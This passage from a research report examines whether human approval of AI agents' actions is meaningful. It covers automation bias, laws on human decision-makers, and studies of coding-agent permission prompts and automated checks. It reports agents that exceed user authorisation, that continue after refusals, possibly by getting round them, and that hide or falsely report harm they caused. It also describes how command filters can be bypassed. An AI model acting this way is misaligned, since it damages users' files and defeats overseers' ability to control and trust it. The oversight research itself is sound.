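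Sagan's other two mechanisms are common-mode error, in which one fault defeats every component at once, and overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they trust the backup. His example of overcompensation is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Managers at Thiokol, the company whose engineers had warned about the seals in the booster rockets, first supported postponing the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that each joint had a backup seal, but the cold had made both seals less resilient. Other scholars explain the decision differently. Diane Vaughan, for instance, blames NASA procedures that had come to allow risky operations unless someone could prove they were extremely unsafe.

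Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three mechanisms. Common-mode error, modeled as terrorists infiltrating the guard force, reduced security as the force grew, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. He built the model largely from Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows only what would happen if people behaved as Sagan expects.

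### What made some checks more than nominal

Giving the checker separate information probably matters more than adding a person, but that information has to shape the checker's judgement. The students had accurate gauges in front of them and still followed the aid. A good double check probably differs in its timing, because a nurse who starts from the original order has her own answer before she hears anyone else's.

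A checker's power to refuse is hard to protect when there is a deadline. An inquiry into the Challenger accident criticised a "silent safety" system that lacked resources, staff, independence and authority. Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a safety culture "straining to hold together the vestiges" of a once robust programme. NASA did create the independent technical authority, but after the first of two planned return flights it moved the role into its existing engineering organisations. In 2005 an oversight panel found that NASA had improved significantly. However, the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Seen as Improving but With a Ways to Go* reports that seven of the panel's 26 members wrote separately that the agency still put schedule ahead of safety. Banks face a similar problem. The Federal Reserve expects banks to validate a model before first using it,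 but accepts that an urgent business need may force them to start without validation. It then recommends limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

A low volume of cases gives checkers time to investigate. An assessor under IEC 61508 can spend weeks on one design, and NASA's authority was meant to rule on exceptions, whereas a ward nurse has to interrupt a colleague repeatedly for double-checks. Results were better when nurses chose which doses to double-check, which fits this explanation, though no study here varied only the number of checks.

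### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The nurse who prepares a dose and the nurse who checks it work at about the same speed. Westbrook and colleagues measured an average of 6.4 minutes per double check, or 107 hours for 1,000 doses. If an AI agent made 1,000 requests a day and each took as long to check, a company would need 13 or 14 people to review them. At that pace, one person would take about two years to check all 40,000 pairs of customer records. The agent also has to wait for its reviewer, so even a reviewer with no deadline of her own soon delays everyone else.

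Banks deal with volume by examining the model instead of each of its outputs. A company can do the same with an agent, and probably should. But this doesn't satisfy the strict rule, which requires a person to look at each deletion the agent proposes.

A second nurse has the same kind of training as the first and can redo the calculation. But someone who approves an agent's change to a program may be unable to write the change herself, or even to follow it fully. A company that bought the agent may also know little about how the agent works. The Federal Reserve's guidance acknowledges that outside vendors may not hand over the code, data or methods behind their models, but it still expects banks to validate those models.

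Older arrangements also work partly through fear. A clerk who enters a false payment risks her job if the checker notices, so having a checker prevents some fraud from being attempted. An AI agent has no job to lose, and after a refusal it may submit a slightly different request within seconds. If a reviewer stops 80% of bad requests and judges each one independently, an agent that tries the same harmful action three times has a 49% chance of getting at least one request through.

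## What do laws require of the human decider?

Some laws require a person to make the decision, while others require only that a person can stop the system, or review its decision if someone complains. The main rules also differ on whether this person must be independent of the system and its operator, whether they must see the underlying evidence, and whether they can refuse.

Most of these rules cover decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or medical treatment, or who is fired. Few mention irreversibility. The agent's deletion of 40,000 customer records would probably need no human approval under any of the binding rules below, even though it could harm 300 customers.

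### The EU AI Act requires someone who can intervene

Many of the duties in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the Act's article on human oversight as of 27 July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. All of this applies only "as appropriate and proportionate".

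Article 14 clearly requires that a person be able to refuse an AI system's output, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. A system could rank job applicants all day under one person's supervision, as long as she is able to step in. Whether she does depends as much on her employer as on the system's design. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that oversight relies on a person with enough AI literacy, training and authority to notice when something is wrong.

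Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system's output. But awareness may not be enough, since training about automation bias only partly helped the students in Skitka's flight simulator. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum rate at which overseers must catch the system's errors, or require anyone to measure that rate.

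It doesn't guarantee access to the evidence either. A person can interpret an output correctly without checking it against the case file. A bank employee might understand exactly what a credit score of 540 means without opening the application, and so never notice that the system read the applicant's income from the wrong line.

The exception is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually by comparing their faces with a database. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the closest the Act comes to the strict rule. However, Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, allows the person operating the system to be one of the two. The second person may work for the same organisation, and Article 14(5) doesn't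 prohibit her from learning her colleague's answer first. The check would then resemble the hospital double-checks in which the second nurse already knew the dose.

The two-person rule also has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Article 14(5) does not limit the exception to emergencies, though the need for speed may justify it in some cases, such as when police are looking for an abducted child.

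None of these oversight duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

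### When a score is already the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person express their view, contest the decision and obtain human intervention, which may come only after the automated decision has been made.

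In 2018, EU data protection authorities adopted guidelines meant to stop companies from avoiding Article 22's limits on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click yes on each result. Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision, and that person should consider all the relevant data. Article 22 itself doesn't specify what evidence the person should consider or whether they must be able to reject the automated result.

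The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA (C-634/21), a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA disclosed little, and maintained that it only supplied information while its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal.

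The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which would not have made a decision, or from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Under this reasoning, a person's final approval does not by itself make a decision a human one. If a loan officer nearly always accepts an AI agent's recommendations, its recommendation to reject a loan might count as the decision. But the judgment sets no percentage for excessive reliance, and a high rate of agreement alone can't show whether the officer checks the recommendations.

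Article 22 may change. The Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR together with its changes to the AI Act, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the GDPR amendments were still being negotiated.

### Britain tests whether human involvement is "meaningful"

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with four new articles, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't define "meaningful". It only requires people applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically. Ministers can specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement, if Parliament approves.

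The new articles also allow more automation. A company may fully automate most significant decisions if it tells the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The main restriction is that decisions using especially sensitive data, such as health records, still need meaningful human involvement unless an exception applies. For other decisions, the law mostly provides human intervention afterwards, to people who ask for it. Green's objection to later review suggests that such intervention helps least when the harm is irreversible.

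Under a further exception, police can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as avoiding harm to an investigation. But they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, even if the affected person doesn't ask.

The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An officer with a reject button she never uses would be enough to keep a decision out of that category, but she would probably not count as meaningful involvement under the general test. Roughly, the general test requires someone to examine the decisions, while the intelligence services need only an approval gate.

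The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance about automated decision-making from 31 March to 29 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office opened consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling* (2026). The law firm Stevens & Bolton reads the guidance as requiring a decision-maker with real authority who understands the basis of the automated output and can challenge or override it, so rubber-stamping would not qualify. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, adds that review should be timely and competent. None of these requirements excludes a reviewer with a conflict of interest, such as the manager who bought the system and promised savings from it.

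Employers have a reason to overstate the human role, because the specific safeguards for solely automated decisions don't apply if a person is meaningfully involved. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its finding that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions". Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that many had described their tools as decision support. Some may have misunderstood the law, and 30 employers are too few to show how common the problem is, but the finding suggests that regulators can't rely on what an organisation says about its own reviewers.

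### California gives denials of care to clinicians

California's SB 1120, enacted in 2024, covers health insurers that use software to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues may do so.

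This law is the clearest about what evidence the decider must consider. The clinician must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history where applicable, and the individual clinical circumstances. An AI-written summary could help her navigate the file, but if she reads only the summary, she has arguably not reviewed the medical history. When the insurer writes to the treating provider about a denial, it must also give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so the provider can call the person who refused the treatment. This comes close to requiring a decision owner, because the named person has both the power to decide and the material needed for the decision.

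The rule applies only to denials. Software may still approve a request without a clinician, presumably because an unnecessary scan usually does less harm than a missed cancer treatment. Approving a dangerous treatment can also cause harm, but the treating doctor has already judged that the patient needs it.

SB 1120 also sets deadlines. Insurers generally have five business days to decide after receiving the information they need, and at most 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health. But the law sets no minimum time for the clinician to spend on a file, and it doesn't require her to form a view before seeing the software's recommendation. She may also work for the insurer, which usually saves money when she denies a request. "Do expert reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes?" covers how such reviews have worked in practice.

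Arizona has gone a little further on independence. Its House Bill 2175, passed in 2025 and applicable from mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to personally review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The law therefore requires independence of information, although the director still works for the insurer.

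### California's law on firing by algorithm

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, which covers employers that use automated systems to discipline or fire people. He had vetoed an earlier bill in 2025 because he thought it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses using harmless tools, HR Dive reported. The new law takes effect on 1 July 2027.

According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system when deciding to discipline or fire someone. If the employer relies primarily on the system, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The human can use the data behind the system's output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews. If the human finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use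 it for the decision.

This gives the reviewer a real veto over the output but not over the dismissal, since the employer may still fire the employee on other grounds. The evidence requirement is weaker than it first appears, because the law lets the reviewer rely on the same data the system used. Suppose a warehouse system recommends firing a packer because its scanner recorded only half of her parcels. A reviewer who checks the recommendation against the scanner data will find that the numbers match. To discover the fault, the reviewer would have to check something else, such as the parcels that left the packer's station. In the formula for two checkers, the errors of a reviewer who checks only the scanner data can have a correlation close to 1 with the system's errors.

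Earlier drafts were also stricter. An analysis by the California Legislature describes a version that required the human reviewer to conduct an independent investigation and compile the supporting information. The final law requires neither. The bill's digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show other cuts. Earlier versions covered "deactivation", which is how app-based platforms cut off their workers. They also gave workers a copy of the last 12 months of data the system had used, but a later version replaced the copy with a description. Lawmakers also removed a provision allowing workers to sue for damages.

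"Primarily" is undefined, so an employer could claim that the system was only one of several factors. But in a civil action over these duties, once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the law. Employers will therefore want records of what their reviewers did. The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes three hours of a manager's time at $50 an hour, skipping it saves $150, so the penalty alone would deter an employer only if it expected at least a 30% chance of having to pay. Courts can also award other relief, including punitive damages, which may deter employers more.

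### Weapons and nuclear launch decisions

The US Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it allows such weapons under certain conditions.

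The most demanding human decision comes earlier, when senior officials must review and approve certain autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before it fields them. These officials are further from the weapon's developers than the operator is, and they can refuse. But they decide about a type of weapon and will never see the particular vehicle or building it attacks. The directive also requires a weapon to stop or request further input from the operator if it cannot complete an engagement within the time and area limits its commander intended.

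For nuclear weapons, American policy is stricter about who acts. The defence authorisation act for 2025, which became law in December 2024, states that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement was a political commitment with no means of verification.

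Neither text specifies what information the president would have to see. An AI system could combine satellite and radar data into a single warning that an attack is under way, and the president might then have only minutes to respond. A human would make the decision, but every fact behind it could come from the system. The American provision partly addresses this problem because it also covers validating communications from command authorities. But it does not cover access to the original sensor data. A president could hardly interpret such data alone, so independent information would have to come from specialists with separate sources.

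International talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a binding treaty. A group of government experts meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The group's 2025 draft text calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States could all accept that phrase and still disagree about whether it requires a human to approve each attack. The group works by consensus, so one state can block agreement. It is due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

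### Singapore's guidance covers irreversible actions directly

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and published a second version in May. The framework is non-binding guidance. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints and lists irreversible actions separately from high-stakes ones. Its examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. It is the only rule in this section that clearly covers the operations manager's 40,000 records.

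IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default if the human supervisor can't be reached. Reviewers should have enough expertise to evaluate the proposed action, and for high-risk actions an organisation can require them to write a justification before they approve or reject.

The framework takes the opposite approach to SB 1120 on evidence. It advises organisations to keep approval requests short and clear "instead of providing long logs or raw data", and to add useful information such as the risk of the action or a confidence score. This is sensible, since a reviewer who gets 40,000 rows may not read any of them. But if the agent writes the short request and calculates the confidence score, the manager depends on the agent's account. IMDA itself warns that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

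In one of the framework's case studies, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy shows the user both a complex command and a plain-language explanation of it, including any side effects. An expert can compare the two, but a user who doesn't understand the command still has to trust the explanation. The operations manager could similarly see the agent's summary first and open the matched pairs of records with one click.

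IMDA wants organisations to keep auditing their reviewers, a step few of the other rules include. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since a low override rate or a very short response time may be a sign of rubber-stamping. Both signals are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If an agent is wrong once in 100 requests, even a perfect reviewer has about a 67% chance of approving 40 requests in a row. A slow response may only mean that the reviewer was away. These figures can help an organisation decide where to look, but they don't measure how many errors its reviewers miss.

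### The rules compared

The table summarises what each rule requires. "Guidance only" means that the requirement comes from a regulator's interpretation and not from the law itself.

| Rule | Must a human decide? | Independent of system and operator? | Must see the evidence? | Can refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 in general | No, but someone must be able to intervene | No | No, only able to interpret the output | Yes |
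| EU AI Act, Article 14(5), biometric matches | Yes, two people, with exceptions for police and borders | Partly; the operator may be one of them | Not specified | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, with three exceptions | No | Guidance only | Guidance only |
| UK data protection law | Mainly for sensitive data; otherwise on request afterwards | No | Draft guidance only: must understand the basis of the output | Draft guidance only |
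| California SB 1120 | Yes, to deny, delay or modify care | No; may work for the insurer | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 947 | A human must corroborate if the employer relies primarily on the system | No | Either the system's data or other information | Yes, can block use of the output |
| DoD Directive 3000.09 | Not for each strike | Partly, in senior review of certain weapons | Not specified for each strike | Yes, in senior review |
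| US nuclear policy | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | Implied |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Yes, at significant checkpoints (voluntary) | No | No; prefers short requests | Yes |

The independence column is the emptiest. No rule in the table requires independence of role, interest and information together, and the two partial entries cover a second person checking face matches and a review before anyone uses the weapon. The evidence column is nearly as empty, with SB 1120 as the only clear yes. Lawmakers have mostly ensured that someone can say no, but that power is of limited use if the person hasn't seen anything that would give her a reason to use it.

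Requiring access to evidence is probably easier than requiring independence. An insurer may have no doctors who are independent of it, and hiring outsiders for every denial would be expensive. But SB 1120 already lists what the decider has to read. A similar rule for irreversible deletions could require the approver to draw her own random sample of the original records and examine it before the agent may delete any of them.

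## What do people do when an AI agent asks for approval?

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer. Millions of people use them, and the agents can ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day. Users approve nearly all of these requests. In a test with 1,053 people, about six in seven approved a clearly dangerous command.

### How an approval gate works

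An approval gate has four steps:

1. Software classifies the action that the agent proposes.
2. If the action needs approval, the user sees a prompt that describes it.
3. The user approves or refuses, either once or for all similar actions in future.
4. The software runs the action or tells the agent that it may not.

An agent's design determines which actions the user gets to decide on. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The prototype first shows the user a plan, which she can edit and has to accept. After that, each action is handled according to one of three labels that the developers assigned in advance. Uploading a file is labelled always irreversible, so the user must approve it. Scrolling a page is labelled never irreversible, so it runs without a prompt. Clicking a button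 is labelled as possibly irreversible, so an AI model judges whether to ask the user. If the operations manager's agent worked this way and tried to delete the 40,000 customer records by clicking a button, she would see a prompt only if the model judged that the click needed her approval.

Twelve people tried the prototype in hour-long sessions. Some wanted prompts for payments, but half thought approval was unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart. Four wanted an option besides yes and no.

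Anthropic designed its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask before it changes a file or runs a command, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It can read and search the project's files without approval. The user can approve a command once or choose "don't ask again", which makes the approval a standing rule. She can also write such rules herself. A rule that allows code formatters is narrow, but one that allows any Python program permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

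Many users no longer get these prompts by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in "auto mode", in which an AI model, instead of the user, checks actions. If the model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. An update dated 22 October extends this default to most Claude apps on the same plans.

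A refusal may also cover less than the user thinks. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then carried on without asking. The practitioner could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. A user who refuses a command that would read her password file probably means that the agent should not get her passwords at all, but the software may record only that she refused that one command.

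Products also differ in what they ask people to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules that six coding agents apply to their built-in file tools.

| Coding agent | Changing files in the project | Files outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses changes |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks |
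| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses |

These rules don't apply when the agent uses the command line to reach the same file. Most of the products also filter commands, but the filters check only the text of a command. A filter that stops the standard delete command may let through a line of Python that deletes the same file.

### What users approve, and what they stop looking at

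Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier article. They reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people approve requests without checking them. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but suspects that many users approve them by reflex.

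The figure for plans shows that the same users can push back. But people have reasons to reject a plan that don't apply to a command. In the Magentic-UI sessions, participants often edited plans to add their own preferences, and a user who wants a feature built differently has a reason to reject even a safe plan. Few people care how an agent lists a folder's contents. So the gap between 3% and 39% is weak evidence that users neglect the prompts, though it suggests that a plan is a better place to ask them for a decision.

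Many users switch off at least some of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules seem to be very broad. Anthropic gives 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that allow nearly as much, such as any Python program. It also found that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permissions altogether or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed.

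For these users, the approval gate has little practical effect. A company that requires human approval for an agent's commands would have to check its employees' settings as well as the product's features.

### The planted command

To measure how often people catch dangerous requests, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. They used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous.

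Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The automated check behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed six that testers had refused.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused only 5.2% of the commands that the check allowed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If a company had used both and stopped a command whenever the check blocked it or the tester refused it, it would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The 5.2% is based on only six refusals, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. But the difference is in the direction that the argument about correlated misses predicts, perhaps because the commands that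 the check missed were also harder for people to recognise.

Testers stopped about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue probably explains part of this decline, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the position of the planted commands. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, in which case some of the decline would come from comparing different people.

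Even at the start of a session, the testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands. Limiting the number of prompts may help, but something besides fatigue must explain most of the misses. The testers may not have read the prompts, may not have understood them, or may have assumed that a command in a coding study could do no harm.

### How far to trust the test

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. It advertises that users of auto mode on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program). The company also designed the comparison, decided which commands were dangerous, and published the results to justify a change to its product. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but independent researchers could repeat the test fairly cheaply, and it would be worth doing because laws and company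 policies rely so heavily on approval steps.

The testers also had nothing of their own to protect. A developer who sees a command that would erase her own company's database has far more reason to stop than someone paid to work in a practice environment, so the 13.6% is probably too low for people working on systems they care about. Other features of the test would raise the figure, because people tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than a plausible one. The operations manager's request to delete duplicates, for example, wouldn't look dangerous, even though 300 separate customers were among them.

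It is unclear which of these effects is larger. The 13.6% is best read as the detection rate of people who approve commands while doing other work, with little at stake. It is weak evidence of how well a specialist would do with an hour to examine one deletion.

Willison (2026) responds to the announcement in a blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepts the basic point about fatigue and thinks auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that the automated check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims, mainly those about malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads.

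Anthropic doesn't claim that the check can replace every human reviewer. In its earlier article, it reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded what the user authorised, and conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In August it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice assumes that people review more carefully when they know the stakes are high, which may well be true, but the experiment didn't test it. The section "When should an automated check or a fixed limit take the human's place?" discusses what this means for such checks.

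### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model rated how severe the harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

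Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those under manual approval contained an action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison covers real users working on real systems, so it avoids the main weakness of the experiment. But the users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Developers with access to production databases might keep manual approval because their work is riskier, and their sessions would contain more serious harm even if they reviewed every command well. Cautious developers might also prefer manual approval, which would make it look safer than it is.

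The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they also depend on what gets a session flagged. If the safety systems flag many sessions in which the automated check blocked an action before it did harm, those sessions would add to the auto mode total but not to its harmful cases, which would lower its percentage. Some of the harmful actions under manual approval may also have run under a standing rule, without asking anyone for approval.

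The grading may also favor auto mode. If the grading model misses the same kinds of harm as the model that checks the actions, it would miss more of the harm that auto mode allows than of the harm that people allow. Human graders who didn't know which mode each session used could settle this for a sample of the sessions. As it stands, the comparison makes it unlikely that manual approval is much safer in ordinary use, but it can't show that auto mode reduced serious harm by more than half.

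### Prompts that don't show the effect

People may approve harmful commands because they can't see what the commands would do. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

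They consider user review a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't let the user see what the command would do to her files. (The numbers overlap because six reports involve both.)

One of their examples comes from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user asks it to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt then shows a dense script that checks whether the file exists, replaces the word and searches for the result, with an option not to be asked again about the editing command. An expert could work out the effect in a minute or so, but the prompt could have shown the one-word change instead. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. A request to run a setup script may be only a few words long, but its effect depends on what the script contains.

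The command is part of the primary artifact because it is what will run. But a user who reads the command without understanding it is in much the same position as one who reads a summary. A prompt that names a clean-up script would be no more informative to the operations manager than the agent's statement that all 40,000 records are duplicates.

Users can't count on the agent to tell them about the harm afterwards either. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account. Among reports that make clear whether the files could be recovered, the loss was permanent in 40% and took substantial effort to repair in 29%.

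We can't estimate from these reports how often approval fails, because people post about lost files and rarely about the bad commands they refused. The 80 users who had switched off the prompts might have approved the same commands if asked. Still, the study identifies a problem that more attentive users wouldn't solve, because they can't see an effect that the prompt leaves out.

Zhong and colleagues propose asking users to review an agent's file changes afterwards instead of approving each action in advance. Their experimental file system holds the changes in a staging area and lists the files the agent added, altered or deleted, and the user then decides whether to keep them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without it, and users had to answer fewer requests. Staging can't undo the disclosure of information, so the system still asks before the agent opens sensitive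 files.

### What software practitioners report

After their interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and the same person may read some requests carefully and skim others.

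Most people look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and when a request is unexpected (63.6%). More than half would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrator rights (56.1%), and 23.4% would never let it delete anything.

This is close to following the strict rule, with little attention to routine actions and much more to dangerous ones. If practitioners do behave this way, people could approve 97% of requests and still review the few dangerous ones carefully. The planted-command test suggests that people don't do this consistently, though it involved a different group.

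Respondents probably overstated how careful they were, and a third (33.6%) still admitted that they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The researchers recruited through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views on the subject may be overrepresented. In the interviews, practitioners explained why their attention slips. One said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Another described having three hours to deliver some work and reading nothing.

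Whether an agent reads or writes is also a poor guide to whether its actions can be undone. In the survey, 98.1% of respondents were more comfortable granting read-only access, and an agent that only reads can't delete the 40,000 records. But it can read a secret, and a leak can't be undone. Leaks made up 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues classified. Practitioners know that sensitive data needs protection, but they may not know what is in a folder when they let an agent read it.

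Salerno and colleagues warn developers against treating repeated approval as a preference. Some proposed systems learn from a user's past answers and then answer for her. If she approved 40 requests without paying attention because she was tired or had a deadline, such a system would learn to approve similar requests in the future.

### Deciding in advance

If people answer prompts badly, they might do better to set rules beforehand, when they have time to think. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people with no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another had an AI model review them. The third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask"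 or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

The rules gave the weakest protection. People with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than people who approved each one (confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points fewer than the AI reviewer. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but didn't reliably save time once Yan included setup time.

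Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they put off most decisions until later in the day. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. It isn't clear why these participants approved more than those who saw a prompt every time. Writing rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan compared the three designs as wholes and can't isolate the cause.

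Yan's figures imply that the group asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, while Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Several differences in conditions could have contributed. Supervising the agent was the group's main task, the prompts described everyday actions such as spending money, and more than a third of the actions were excessive. Anthropic's testers had coding work to do and met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Models of limited attention, covered in "Which arrangements make human review more than a formality?", suggest that how rarely bad actions appear matters a good deal.

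The comparison shows at least that approval prompts have no fixed detection rate, so a company can't assume either figure applies to its own reviewers.

### A refusal from outside the workflow

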